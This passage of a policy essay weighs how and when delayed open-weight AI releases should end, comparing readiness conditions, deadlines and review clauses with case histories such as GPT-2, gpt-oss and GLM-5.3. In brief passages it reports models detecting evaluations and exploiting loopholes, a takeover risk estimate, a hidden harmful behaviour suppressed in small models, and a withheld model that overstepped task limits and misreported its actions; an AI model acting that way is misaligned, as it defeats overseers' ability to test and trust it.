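An open model should reach the red zone at a lower capability than a hosted one, because publication exposes it to everyone at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tricks to organizations with resources comparable to the developer's own. A hosted service can admit some of these groups and refuse others. But the framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be.

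The framework also doesn't set a level of resilience that would be enough. Tse and colleagues give examples of what counts, such as teaching people to recognize disinformation, improving defenses against hacking and requiring sellers to check DNA orders. Someone could measure each of these, for instance by finding what share of DNA suppliers screen their customers.

A suspended release waits for "re-evaluation", but it is unclear what would trigger it. Tse and colleagues tell developers to test again when they change the training data, training methods, model design, ability to use tools or method of release. These triggers are all changes to the model or its release, so none would apply if a model sat unchanged for a year while DNA suppliers started screening every order, even though the case for release would have improved. Tse and colleagues also tell developers to review their thresholds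 periodically, but the purpose is to check whether rising capabilities have shifted them, and the framework sets no interval.

CFG is more critical of leaving the judgment to developers. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it warned of a potentially high risk that the model could help with weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it. As CFG acknowledges, general benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking.

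In its shorter article, CFG makes the same complaint about OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI deliberately trained the model to do harm and decided that it was not substantially more dangerous than other available models. CFG calls this comparison a "moving target" because it depends on what other companies have released and on OpenAI's internal rules.

CFG proposes tiers that allow more openness for models with better evidence of safety. It calls for "concrete, testable safety criteria" and would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and test methods. Formal international standards would be better, but the bodies that write them work too slowly. CFG doesn't propose the threshold levels itself. Its approach would also give results that change over time, since an evaluator would judge a model under current conditions. That may be unavoidable for any test of readiness, but it makes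 it more important that someone outside the company can check the result.

| | Measurable level of readiness | Who decides | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | None so far | The company | None, though the stages should move quickly |
| Tse and colleagues | None, only an overall judgment | Chiefly the developer | None, and no set interval for re-evaluation |
| CFG | Asks for testable criteria but sets no levels | Safety institutes would develop the thresholds that developers apply | None |

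CFG is the most explicit about how long the wait could last. It accepts that some models may never fit into any safe tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them, and it holds that a model nobody can release safely "must not be released at all". Critics who suspect that a readiness condition may amount to a permanent ban are right about these models.

### Where attackers may keep the advantage

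Waiting for defenses makes sense only if defenses can improve enough. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that defenses can do so in two important fields. They argue that a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses should spread widely when it favors defenders, but that states should restrict it when it favors attackers and could cause catastrophic harm.

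Hendrycks and colleagues consider biology the clearest case for restriction. Like Amodei, they think defenses would take too long, while a pathogen multiplies by itself. Critical infrastructure is also hard to defend, because operators may leave software unrepaired for years or decades. A plant may be unable to stop for an update, or the company that wrote the software may have closed. A web browser that receives frequent updates is much easier to protect. They also cite the American effort to build a shield against nuclear missiles during the Cold War, which cost a great deal and didn't remove the attackers' advantage.

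Some proponents of waiting think publishing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than having a rival superpower steal it, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to use a biological weapon. They therefore suggest an international agreement, inspired by the Biological Weapons Convention, not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Virologists could still use such a model after an identity check.

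Under this proposal, states would agree on a capability limit, and the ban would have no end date. But improvements in society's defenses would not change the limit, which also needs a better definition. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that some systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. If a benchmark score is enough, the ban would have covered such systems immediately. If the model must help someone succeed in a real laboratory, the ban would start later, and testers would need much more expensive experiments to know when.

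Thinking Machines is less certain whether a model that finds software flaws would help attackers more than defenders. The disagreement affects how long to wait, because more time won't make release safe if attackers have a lasting advantage. If the balance can change, the wait may eventually end, which raises the question of what would change it.

### When withholding has a price in safety

The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* complicates the case for waiting, which has so far treated safety as a reason to withhold a model and everything else as a reason to publish it. The post responds to Anthropic's statement that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The main concern was biological weapons.

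The author estimates that open models with this ability would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-protected closed models had it. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. The author puts COVID deaths at about 30 million and thinks open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar disaster by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.3 points or some chance of worse disasters. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many competent terrorists would try.

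If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the yearly damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion. The author doubts that publishing the weights, rather than just hosting the model, would bring economic benefits that large. On these considerations alone, the release would do more harm than good.

Yet the author concludes that the benefits probably outweigh the costs, because open weights could reduce a larger risk. The author estimates a roughly 30% chance that AI systems will escape human control and take over, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, through takeover and other causes. Researchers outside the leading companies can study open models closely and may find ways to prevent these outcomes. Open models also show the public what AI can do.

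The conclusion is sensitive to very small changes in the larger risk. An average loss of 20% of a population of 8 billion means 1.6 billion deaths. If open models cause 100,000 deaths in a year, they have to remove only about one part in 16,000 of that risk to save as many lives. But if they increase it by the same amount, for example by helping more groups build powerful AI, they cause twice as many expected deaths. Effects this small are very hard to estimate, and it is hard even to be sure whether they raise or lower the risk. In the comments, a reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, and the author agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain.

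The author would not campaign for such a release, because many people would die for an uncertain benefit. A company that went ahead on its own would be acting aggressively. But the author thinks the people who worry most about AI takeover shouldn't campaign against the release either, and should instead press companies to keep their existing safety promises and be honest about the dangers.

The conclusion applies only to one level of capability. The author expects open release to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. Releasing models that accelerate research on new biological weapons would also be much harder to defend. But the author might accept even very capable open models if the problem of controlling AI seemed basically solved.

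*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* also identifies a defense worth waiting for. The author thinks DNA suppliers could remove most of the danger at this first level by using better screening software and seriously checking their customers. Removing virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third. A developer could therefore hold a model back until a specific condition was met, namely that suppliers had improved their screening. Screening would no longer remove most of the risk, though, once models could help with advanced weapons research.

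### Judgment and fixed tests

Proposals for readiness conditions are easy to criticize when they require a level of readiness that no one measures and set no end date. Under any of the three policies in the table, a developer can keep a model private without saying what would change its mind. If it also raises its standard as the frontier advances, it can delay release indefinitely.

The best argument for waiting is that a fixed test can miss the threat that matters. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that earlier evaluations of open models had tested the version the developer released, not one an attacker had retrained. For gpt-oss, these OpenAI researchers instead trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. A company that had promised in advance to publish any model that passed the earlier evaluations would have been bound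 by a test that ignored retraining.

Testing the wrong kind of AI system can be just as misleading. CFG compares two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies concentrated on specialized tools for designing proteins and other biological parts, and gave general-purpose models little attention. The research organization RAND studied the general-purpose models and found them close to expert level. Both reports concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat without human expertise, but they differed greatly on how urgent the problem was. A release test based only on the National Academies report could have passed a language model that worried RAND's researchers.

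Models can also undermine a test. Tse and colleagues warn that the most advanced models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. An experienced evaluator can refuse to trust suspiciously good results, even if the model has passed under the written rule.

These are good reasons to let someone stop a release that has passed every test, but much weaker reasons to leave the standard unwritten. Once people notice a gap, they can usually add a test for it. This happened with deliberate retraining, which Thinking Machines used on Inkling and which Tse and colleagues now treat as a necessary step before open release. Judgment can also be too cautious. If the evaluator gives no reasons, outsiders can't distinguish a real threat from an imagined one, or from a company's wish to protect its sales.

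A condition can be specific without having an end date. "Publish when nine in ten water utilities have installed the repair" lets the developer wait as long as the repairs take, but others would notice if the developer raised the threshold. An evaluator who finds a new danger could add a second requirement, explain it and say what evidence would remove the concern. An evaluator who can't name any such evidence, or any defense that might improve, is in the same position as a developer who waits and learns nothing.

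## The case for delay with a deadline and criteria fixed in advance

Under a rule that counts repaired water utilities, everyone knows what a developer is waiting for, but the wait can continue after it has stopped serving its purpose. If another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, attackers will have the capability whether or not the utilities are ready. People who take the middle position accept delay but want a rule that ends it.

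Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why delay has a limit even if no rule sets one. She was responding to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few companies. But any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper to reach, so stopping novices from getting help with smallpox means watching more people each year. Toner compares this to a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

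Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available. She thinks society can lengthen it at either end. Trials that measure how much models help people make biological weapons give earlier warning, and short delays to open releases postpone wide availability. She supports both. But she thinks it is a mistake to rely mainly on restricting access, especially for more than a couple of years.

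She doesn't propose a legal deadline, since the spread of the technology already sets a practical one. That deadline is hard to plan around because nobody knows the date in advance. It also doesn't oblige any particular developer to publish, so a company can keep a model's weights private long after everyone else has caught up. If a rule set the date, utilities and software vendors would have something to work toward, and the public would know when to expect an answer about that model.

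The buffer may also be too short to help much. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances of adapting if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years, on top of economic disruption and geopolitical turmoil. She also doesn't apply her argument to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to that.

### What a buffer costs

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026), an article in the legal and security publication Lawfare, describes the drawbacks of restricting access to AI models to gain time. It starts with Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of organizations access to its Mythos model in April 2026 so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Ee and Kraprayoon think such restricted access is useful because AI finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Developers have to test each repair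 before sending it out, and a bad one can do great damage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did at airports in 2024.

But while the buffer lasts, only some organizations have the model, most people go without any benefits it would bring, and outsiders can't easily check the developer's claims about it. Ee and Kraprayoon think society has to decide collectively which capabilities justify these drawbacks.

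They compare a wasted buffer to China's zero-Covid policy. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA vaccines and too few elderly people took them, so a large wave of deaths followed when the policy ended. A known end date might have pushed officials to vaccinate the elderly sooner, but critics of deadlines fear this kind of harm when restrictions end.

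Ee and Kraprayoon want an "exit strategy" modeled on the American program that developed COVID vaccines. The government would identify which defenders need help first, fund tools that work inside a hospital or a water plant, and send engineers to install them. The strategy lists these tasks but sets no date for completing them. Many of these defenders have underinvested in security for years and can't compete with banks for skilled staff. A deadline alone won't change that, so whoever sets one also has to fund the work.

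### Restrictions that end without a deadline

In *Thoughts on open source AI*, Sam Marks (2023) argues that a permanent ban on publishing powerful models would be naive because the world around a model changes. For example, releasing GPT-5 would hardly be a catastrophe in 2100 if people were colonizing Mars with the help of a trustworthy superintelligence. Marks proposes testing what new harm a model could do if its weights were public, telling the people affected, and helping them prepare. The developer would be free to publish once society could withstand those harms.

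The idea of delaying release until a fixed deadline comes from responsible disclosure in computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw warns the affected organizations, gives them reasonable time to fix it, and then may publish the details. When Google found a way to break SHA-1, a widely used cryptographic function, it gave people 90 days to stop using it. The deadline gives people a reason to act, since attackers will have the details once it passes. CEPS (2026), a European think tank, sees Anthropic's decision to share Mythos with defenders first as the possible start of a similar norm for advanced AI.

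Marks agrees with the middle position that restrictions should end, but deliberately leaves out the deadline. Under this proposal, if society needs a decade to defend itself against a catastrophic capability, the developer has to wait a decade. Marks concedes that other parties "could drag their feet forever" and suggests that governments fine companies that put too little effort into the necessary changes.

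A commenter on the post predicted that the result would be an effective ban, because there are too many possible harms for anyone to rule them all out, small developers couldn't afford the evaluations, and nobody would have much incentive to certify that society was ready. Marks, who endorsed the proposal only about 50%, had already admitted that if dangerous models arrive soon and defenses don't, the protocol "basically boils down to a ban on open source AI with extra steps".

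### Building an end into the rule

A sunset clause ends a restriction on a set date unless someone renews it, so a panel cannot delay a model's release indefinitely by failing to meet.

A sunset clause on a legal ban, though, only permits the developer to publish. A company that earns more from hosted access may still keep the weights private. A real release date therefore also requires a duty to publish or some reward for publishing.

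A deadline also does little if the person who set it can move it. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic announced the delay in November 2026 and said it might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". That delay didn't concern open weights, but it illustrates the problem because Anthropic itself decides whether its progress is satisfactory. A stricter rule would allow an extension only with a new written finding that names the unmet criterion, gives current evidence instead of repeating earlier reasons, and explains what more time should change.

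Even if every finding is honest, a release can be delayed indefinitely because some criterion will often remain unmet. Capping the number of times a delay can be renewed prevents this. Supporters of open-ended waiting will like the cap least of these measures, because it can end a delay that everyone still thinks is justified.

Criteria tied to a named model keep the requirements from rising as frontier models improve. The drafters also have to define their terms. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. If a government wrote an open-weight rule this way, officials could decide afterward which models it covered.

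Delaying a release protects people only if defenders use the time. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which models the welfare effects of release policies, recommends tying a defender-first window to milestones of deployed protection. These include tested patches, protected assets, repairs to open-source code that other software depends on, and support for organizations that couldn't otherwise put a fix in place. Commey also describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026 to pass software flaws found with AI to people who can repair them. The White House said Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws but gave no repair times. Under a milestone rule, flaws would count only once someone had repaired them.

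Commey sets no final date for these milestones, so a few utilities that never install their patches could delay a release for years. But if there is only a deadline, the time can run out before anyone has repaired anything, so the middle position needs both milestones and a deadline.

Circumstances can also change during a delay. Commey proposes a release memorandum that states the period the decision covers and names the groups it affects. For each group, the memorandum would estimate the chance of getting the capability with and without the release, and give evidence of how readily the group would use access to cause harm or provide protection. It would also list events that would each trigger a review of the decision before the next generation of models: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy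 promised protections.

A list like this makes it harder for decision-makers to ignore inconvenient news. Newly released foreign weights generally weaken the case for holding back a similar model, while missing protections strengthen it. The rest of the memorandum would be hard to fill in, because nobody has measured how long attackers or defenders take to obtain a substitute for a withheld model. But if the developer writes down its guesses, others can later check how accurate they were.

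### Proposals that come close

Explicit proposals for a sunset clause or a default release date for frontier weights are rare. The most drastic related proposal is Jake Gold's. *An open letter to Dario* (2026), by Gold, an engineer, asks Anthropic's chief executive to support a law requiring any company that offers a model to the public to publish its weights the same day. Models used only for research or inside the company would be exempt. The law would create a duty to publish, which a sunset clause does not, but it would remove the defender-first window unless the company gave defenders the model before its public launch. It might also encourage companies to keep their best models for themselves.

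The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving AI companies protection from antitrust law if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. The companies want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. The American think tank argues that developers now turn to Chinese models partly because they can't plan around American releases, which are voluntary and irregular. Each model would first have to pass independent risk evaluations, so the schedule covers only models that pass and doesn't settle what happens to one that keeps failing.

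Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a deadline for publishing a small "analog" of a frontier model, rather than the frontier model itself. A company would have to publish the analog within one to three months of launching the frontier model. The analog would be trained on the same data and have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, or 5 to 50 billion for a frontier model with a trillion. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000 to make and host.

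Researchers would develop safety methods on the analog and then apply them to the large model. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, researchers found a way to suppress a hidden harmful behavior in a model with half a billion parameters. When they transferred the method to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the behavior's frequency fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. That is encouraging, but those models are tiny by frontier standards. The analog would also be of little use to people who want to run or adapt the best models, because Upadhyay and colleagues intend it to be too weak to replace the original. Companies would have to check the analog for possible misuse before releasing it, which could conflict with the deadline if the analog failed.

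A forum post, *Proposal: The Glasswing Standard*, would give a standing group of organizations two to three months with each new model before its public launch. Each organization would report publicly on whether it thought the model was safe yet. The reports would be advisory at first, but governments could later require a supermajority of the group to approve a release. The post is about launches in general rather than weights, and under the supermajority rule a model that never won approval would stay unreleased. Its most useful idea for a release clause is the track record the reports would create, because after several models people could see which organizations judged risks well and how long defenders needed.

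A commenter objected that early access would go to organizations with ties to existing power, and that a few months is a large part of a model's useful life. The post's author replied that the organizations with early access could rotate and that developers could monitor how they used the model. The commenter doubted that rotation would help if the eligible organizations all resembled one another. A deadline for public release would limit the early users' advantage, but only if the public eventually got the same model.

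### An illustrative clause

The clause below, invented as an example, applies to a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that controls small water systems.

1. On day 0, the developer gives vetted software vendors and security teams access to the model. It may not publish the weights before day 180 unless defenders meet all three criteria sooner.
2. The criteria are that (a) vendors have released tested patches for 95% of the serious flaws the model found in its first 30 days; (b) 90% of 2,000 listed utilities have installed those patches or disconnected the affected equipment from the internet; and (c) after an outside team has retrained the model for attack, it breaks into no more than 5% of fully patched test systems.
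3. An independent panel publishes progress on each criterion every 30 days. It cannot change the criteria or add new ones.
4. On day 180, the panel may renew the hold once, for 90 days. It must publish a finding that names the unmet criterion and explains what the extra time will change.
5. If another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, the panel has 14 days to test it. If that model is equivalent for attacks on water systems, the hold ends.
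6. When the hold ends, the developer publishes the weights.

The hold's length is a guess based on how quickly open models catch up. AISI estimates that they lag by four to seven months (roughly 120 to 210 days) on its hacking tests, and Ee and Kraprayoon estimate a general lag of about eight months. A 180-day hold falls within that range. By day 270, an equivalent open model would probably exist, so a second renewal would achieve little.

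#### Defenders meet the criteria early

Suppose vendors finish their patches by day 60, utilities reach 90% on day 120, and the outside team completes its test on day 130. The developer then publishes 50 days before the deadline. The utilities' progress brings the release forward, so a developer that wants to publish has a reason to help them. The panel should collect the figures itself, because a developer that would rather sell hosted access has no such reason.

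#### The deadline arrives first

Suppose the vendors have finished and the model has passed the attack test, but only 72% of utilities have installed the patches by day 180. That share has risen by 0.6 percentage points a day since day 60. At that pace it would reach 90% in another 30 days, so the panel has a good reason to renew.

But the remaining utilities probably have the fewest staff and the oldest equipment. If the pace falls to 0.1 points a day, installation reaches only 81% by day 270, and the hold ends with 380 utilities exposed, 180 more than the criterion would have allowed. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an attack would do. Ee and Kraprayoon note that a damaged water plant could take days to restore.

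#### Someone else publishes on day 60

On day 60 the patches are new and hardly any utility has installed them. Then a foreign developer publishes a model that seems just as good at attacking water systems.

The panel has to check what "just as good" means. Commey points out that a model can be an adequate substitute at finding flaws yet be unable to break into a system on its own. A substitute may also be hard to run. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running the model on at least 64 specialized chips, so a small criminal group that downloads the file may be unable to use it. If the held model runs on a single chip, publishing it would still help that group a great deal.

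If the foreign model is equivalent and as easy to run, the hold ends by day 74. Keeping it would barely hinder attackers, and it would deny the held model to defenders who can't use the foreign one for legal or security reasons. But the utilities are no safer than they were on day 59. The foreign release is a reason to rush out the patches, and ending the hold does not mean that society is ready.

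### When the date comes and the danger remains

Suppose the held model can help design a virus rather than attack water systems, and the deadline arrives before anyone has a vaccine. A clause that requires release at the deadline would make the developer give everyone a tool that its own testers believe could start a pandemic. The drafters chose the date before anyone knew how long the defense would take to develop, and nobody can undo the release if they guessed wrong.

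A deadline also gives people who want the release a reason to wait until it passes. A commenter on Marks's post worried that someone would invent a plan to protect society and then use it to justify publishing. People would argue that four years was enough for a biodefense program, then push for release after four years even if no program existed. Attackers would also know the deadline and could plan around it.

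Fixed criteria make the problem worse when testers discover a new danger. If they learn on day 170 that the water model can also disable power stations, none of the three criteria covers it. An emergency exception would solve this, but almost any model has some danger that an official could describe as new, so officials could again use the exception as a veto.

Supporters of deadlines can reply that the capability will spread anyway. This is a strong answer for hacking, where open models are only months behind. It is weaker if one developer is far ahead, or if all the developers who have the capability hold it back. In Anthropic's reply to the industry letter, Amodei suggests that even China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons, because that is in its own interest. If that cooperation worked, the capability might spread only because a developer released its model at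 the deadline.

They can also reply that a deadline makes people prepare faster. In the earlier invented example with two periods, open-ended waiting is worth 4 and a forced release −1 if the developer has a 50% chance of learning the truth in time. The deadline is better than open-ended waiting only if it raises that chance to more than about 78%.

A deadline might speed up repairs at a software company, which can assign more engineers and will be embarrassed if it is late. It is much less likely to speed up a vaccine, or repairs at a utility with no money to spend. So the objection to automatic release holds for models that could cause a pandemic. Automatic release makes sense where defenders can plausibly finish within months and society could recover from an attack if they don't. A deadline can still be useful for other models, but it has to trigger something other than automatic release.

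### What happens when the hold lapses

The sixth part of the illustrative clause could specify an action other than "publish". The table shows what three versions would mean on day 270 if 380 utilities were still exposed.

| The hold lapses into | What happens on day 270 | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer publishes the weights | Attackers get the model while the danger remains |
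| Wider staged access | Any customer who passes an identity check can use the hosted model, and researchers can retrain it there | The weights never come out |
| Public review | The panel holds a hearing, then publishes a decision to release or withhold, with reasons | The panel withholds the model at every review |

If the model is released by default when the deadline passes, critics of readiness conditions get the certainty they want. Supporters of waiting get a protected period for preparation, but they have to accept that an irreversible step may come too early. Default release also puts the most pressure on defenders, who know the model will be released even if they aren't ready.

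If the delay lapses into wider staged access, the option to wait is preserved and more people can use the model, but critics would still lack the freedom and independence that come with having the weights. An incumbent that sells hosted access would welcome this arrangement. Critics should therefore ask for a second deadline for deciding whether to release the weights.

Ending the delay with a public review, rather than automatic release, favors supporters of waiting most, because the review can still decide against release. Critics of the delay get a public decision instead of silence, and the people who want to withhold the model have to explain why. The drafters could strengthen this version by setting the date of the next review in advance and by requiring a supermajority to keep withholding the model, whereas the Glasswing proposal requires a supermajority to release it.

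The choice between automatic release and review at the deadline depends partly on how much harder people work under the threat of release. In the two-period example, a deadline that triggers a review does at least as well as open-ended waiting, provided the review requires few resources and the panel withholds the model until the evidence arrives. A review deadline that raises the chance of learning the truth to 60% is worth 4.8. An automatic-release deadline is worth 6.2 if it raises that chance to 90%, but only 4.4 if it raises it to 80%.

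A government could reasonably let the danger determine how a delay ends. The delay could expire automatically for most software flaws, but end only if the model passes a review for anything that might cause a pandemic. Some models would then fail every review. Their developers and the public would at least know that someone had decided to withhold the models, and could read the reasons and challenge them at the next hearing.

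## How developers and governments have set, changed and ended release delays

Developers have so far delayed models without a readiness clause like this one, and mostly without fixed criteria. Their record still allows a rough test of the critics' charge that incumbents (the leading developers that earn money from controlled access) replace a condition for release with a harder one just as they are about to meet the first.

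Delayed open-weight releases provide the most direct evidence. The table lists each developer's stated condition, any date it set, any later changes and how the delay ended.

| Model | Stated condition | Date | Later change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | None precise, only a fear of misuse | A public update in six months | Release in steps, by size | Largest weights out after 264 days |
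| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | More safety tests | A date in July, then none | The reason for delay changed | Out 25 days after the last postponement |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.AI, 2026) | Two weeks of testing and hardening | August 28 | A stricter license than its predecessor's | Out on August 28 |
| Muse Spark (Meta, 2026) | A more suitable "form" of the model | None | None announced with it | Closed at launch |
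| Grok 2 (xAI, 2025) | Its successor had to be "mature and stable" | "Within a few months" | A promise of "next week" | Out six months after the successor's launch |

### OpenAI's two open releases

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible news stories, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It promised to discuss the decision again in six months but didn't say what would have to change before it published the rest. It published larger versions in May and August, and the largest on November 5, which Commey counts as 264 days after the announcement.

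OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far and had spoken with more than five groups that had built their own copies of GPT-2. Defenses were still incomplete. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone. A strict readiness condition might have kept GPT-2 private for years on that evidence, but OpenAI published it because the harm it had feared had not appeared.

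The 2025 delay looks more like a case of changing release conditions. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised an open-weight model in the coming months. In June, he postponed it until later in the summer because the research team had made an unexpected advance and needed more time. On July 11, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again for more safety tests and said OpenAI did not know how long they would take.

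OpenAI had changed its reason for the delay and no longer gave a release date. But it released gpt-oss on August 5, along with the results of retraining the model to do harm. It launched the stronger GPT-5 two days later, so it may have chosen the timing partly for commercial reasons. OpenAI's publications don't establish how much each reason mattered.

The length of the delay in this case also depends heavily on the starting date. Commey lists gpt-oss as a same-day release because the weights appeared on the day of the formal announcement. The delay was 25 days counting from the July postponement, or 127 days counting from Altman's first promise.

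### A date that held

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company planned to use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Paying customers could already use a hosted version, but Z.AI reserved the most sensitive hacking features for vetted security partners.

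Z.AI released the weights on August 28, exactly two weeks after the announcement, and so kept its deadline, although Cornelißen (2026) writes in *GLM-5.3*, a German article, that the announced date had passed by then. This is the clearest case here of a safety delay ending when the developer had said it would.

Cornelißen adds that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Z.AI had described the work it would do, but not a test result that would have stopped the release. Z.AI's page for the model shows the same hacking scores it announced two weeks earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had scored 24.4% on ExploitBench. The extra work may have made the model refuse dangerous requests more often, but anyone who downloads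 the weights can undo that with further training.

Z.AI's two-week delay was also hardly longer than an ordinary commercial one. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights eleven days later, as Commey records, so Z.AI's safety review may have kept its weights from the public only three days longer. Moonshot doesn't seem to have given safety as its reason for waiting. Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

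The terms of release became stricter. GLM-5.2 came with the MIT license, which allows almost any use. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* noted that Z.AI had not yet announced a license for GLM-5.3 when it presented the model. The license it later chose requires some companies to pass a security review before they sell access to the model. Li Zixuan, the head of Z.AI, said this applies only to organizations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

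A review could make sense for a service with millions of users, but it does nothing to stop a criminal with a private copy. Z.AI decides what the review covers and how to conduct it, and the companies affected are the largest potential competitors of its hosted service. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by eWeek, considers Z.AI's finances unsustainable, so the company has reasons other than security to want some control over rich competitors.

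### Conditions that only the developer can interpret

Meta's case is harder to assess because there is little to check. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, confirmed that the company had tested its 2026 model Muse Spark for biological, chemical and hacking skills and for the risk of losing control of it. He concluded that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing", as Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* reports. Before Meta added safeguards, the model's chemical and biological skills had crossed the company's threshold for high risk. The result without safeguards is the relevant one for open weights because users can remove them.

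The phrase "in its current form" suggests that Meta might publish a different version, perhaps one with less dangerous knowledge. But the statement doesn't describe such a version or give a date for one, so outsiders can't hold Meta to a deadline or a fixed requirement, or prepare for the release.

That uncertainty matters to people who build on Meta's models. Consensus Drift draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Twenty-three of the index's language-model projects build on someone else's open model and disclose which one. Some use several, so they name 36 base models in all, including 14 versions of Meta's Llama. Governments used Llama for national models in Saudi Arabia, Greece and Chile, among others. These projects could have planned around an announced two-year delay, but with no date they have to guess whether to wait, switch to a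 Chinese model or train their own.

xAI's condition had nothing to do with society's defenses. When the company launched Grok 3 in February 2025, Elon Musk promised to publish the weights of Grok 2 once the new model was "mature and stable", probably within a few months. In early August Musk promised the weights for the following week, and xAI published them on August 23. By then it had already launched Grok 4. Musk next promised to open Grok 3 in about six months, replacing a vague condition with an approximate date.

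Under this kind of rule, a company's open models always stay behind its best product. The AI Frontiers commentary complained about this pattern, but xAI arrived at it through its product schedule, without any safety test. A long delay or a missed promise therefore does not by itself show that a developer is using safety as a pretext.

### Delays to hosted models

In 2026, the largest American developers delayed several models that they would never have published as weights. Users would have reached these models only through the developer's computers. The cases show how companies set and lift conditions when they are worried, but they are only indirect evidence of how a company treats an open release.

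| Hosted model | Stated condition | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | Hacking skills too dangerous for general access | None | Safeguarded model of the same class launched in June |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August) | OpenAI could not rule out critical hacking skills | None | Launched in September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September) | A safety "bar" | None | Withheld |
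| New frontier models (Anthropic, November) | Better misuse filters | None | Pause in force when announced |

Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview, according to AllMind AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. The model wrote a working attack on the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, compared with under 1% for Anthropic's previous model. At the time of the announcement, 99% of the serious flaws it had found were still unrepaired.

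Anthropic launched a public version about two months later, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. It had added safeguards that quietly sent certain requests to a weaker model, rather than waiting for repairs elsewhere to be finished. It changed this approach after customers objected to the secrecy. Anthropic could rely on safeguards to end the restriction because it still controlled the model. A developer that publishes weights can't count on any filter staying in place, so a comparable open release might have had to wait much longer. The short delays of hosted models are therefore poor evidence that a readiness condition for open weights would also end quickly.

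OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), and launched it the next month. OpenAI had planned to launch its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). But the new model scored below GPT-6 Astra on two safety evaluations. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) explains that one tested whether the model stayed within the limits of its task and the other tested whether it reported its actions honestly.

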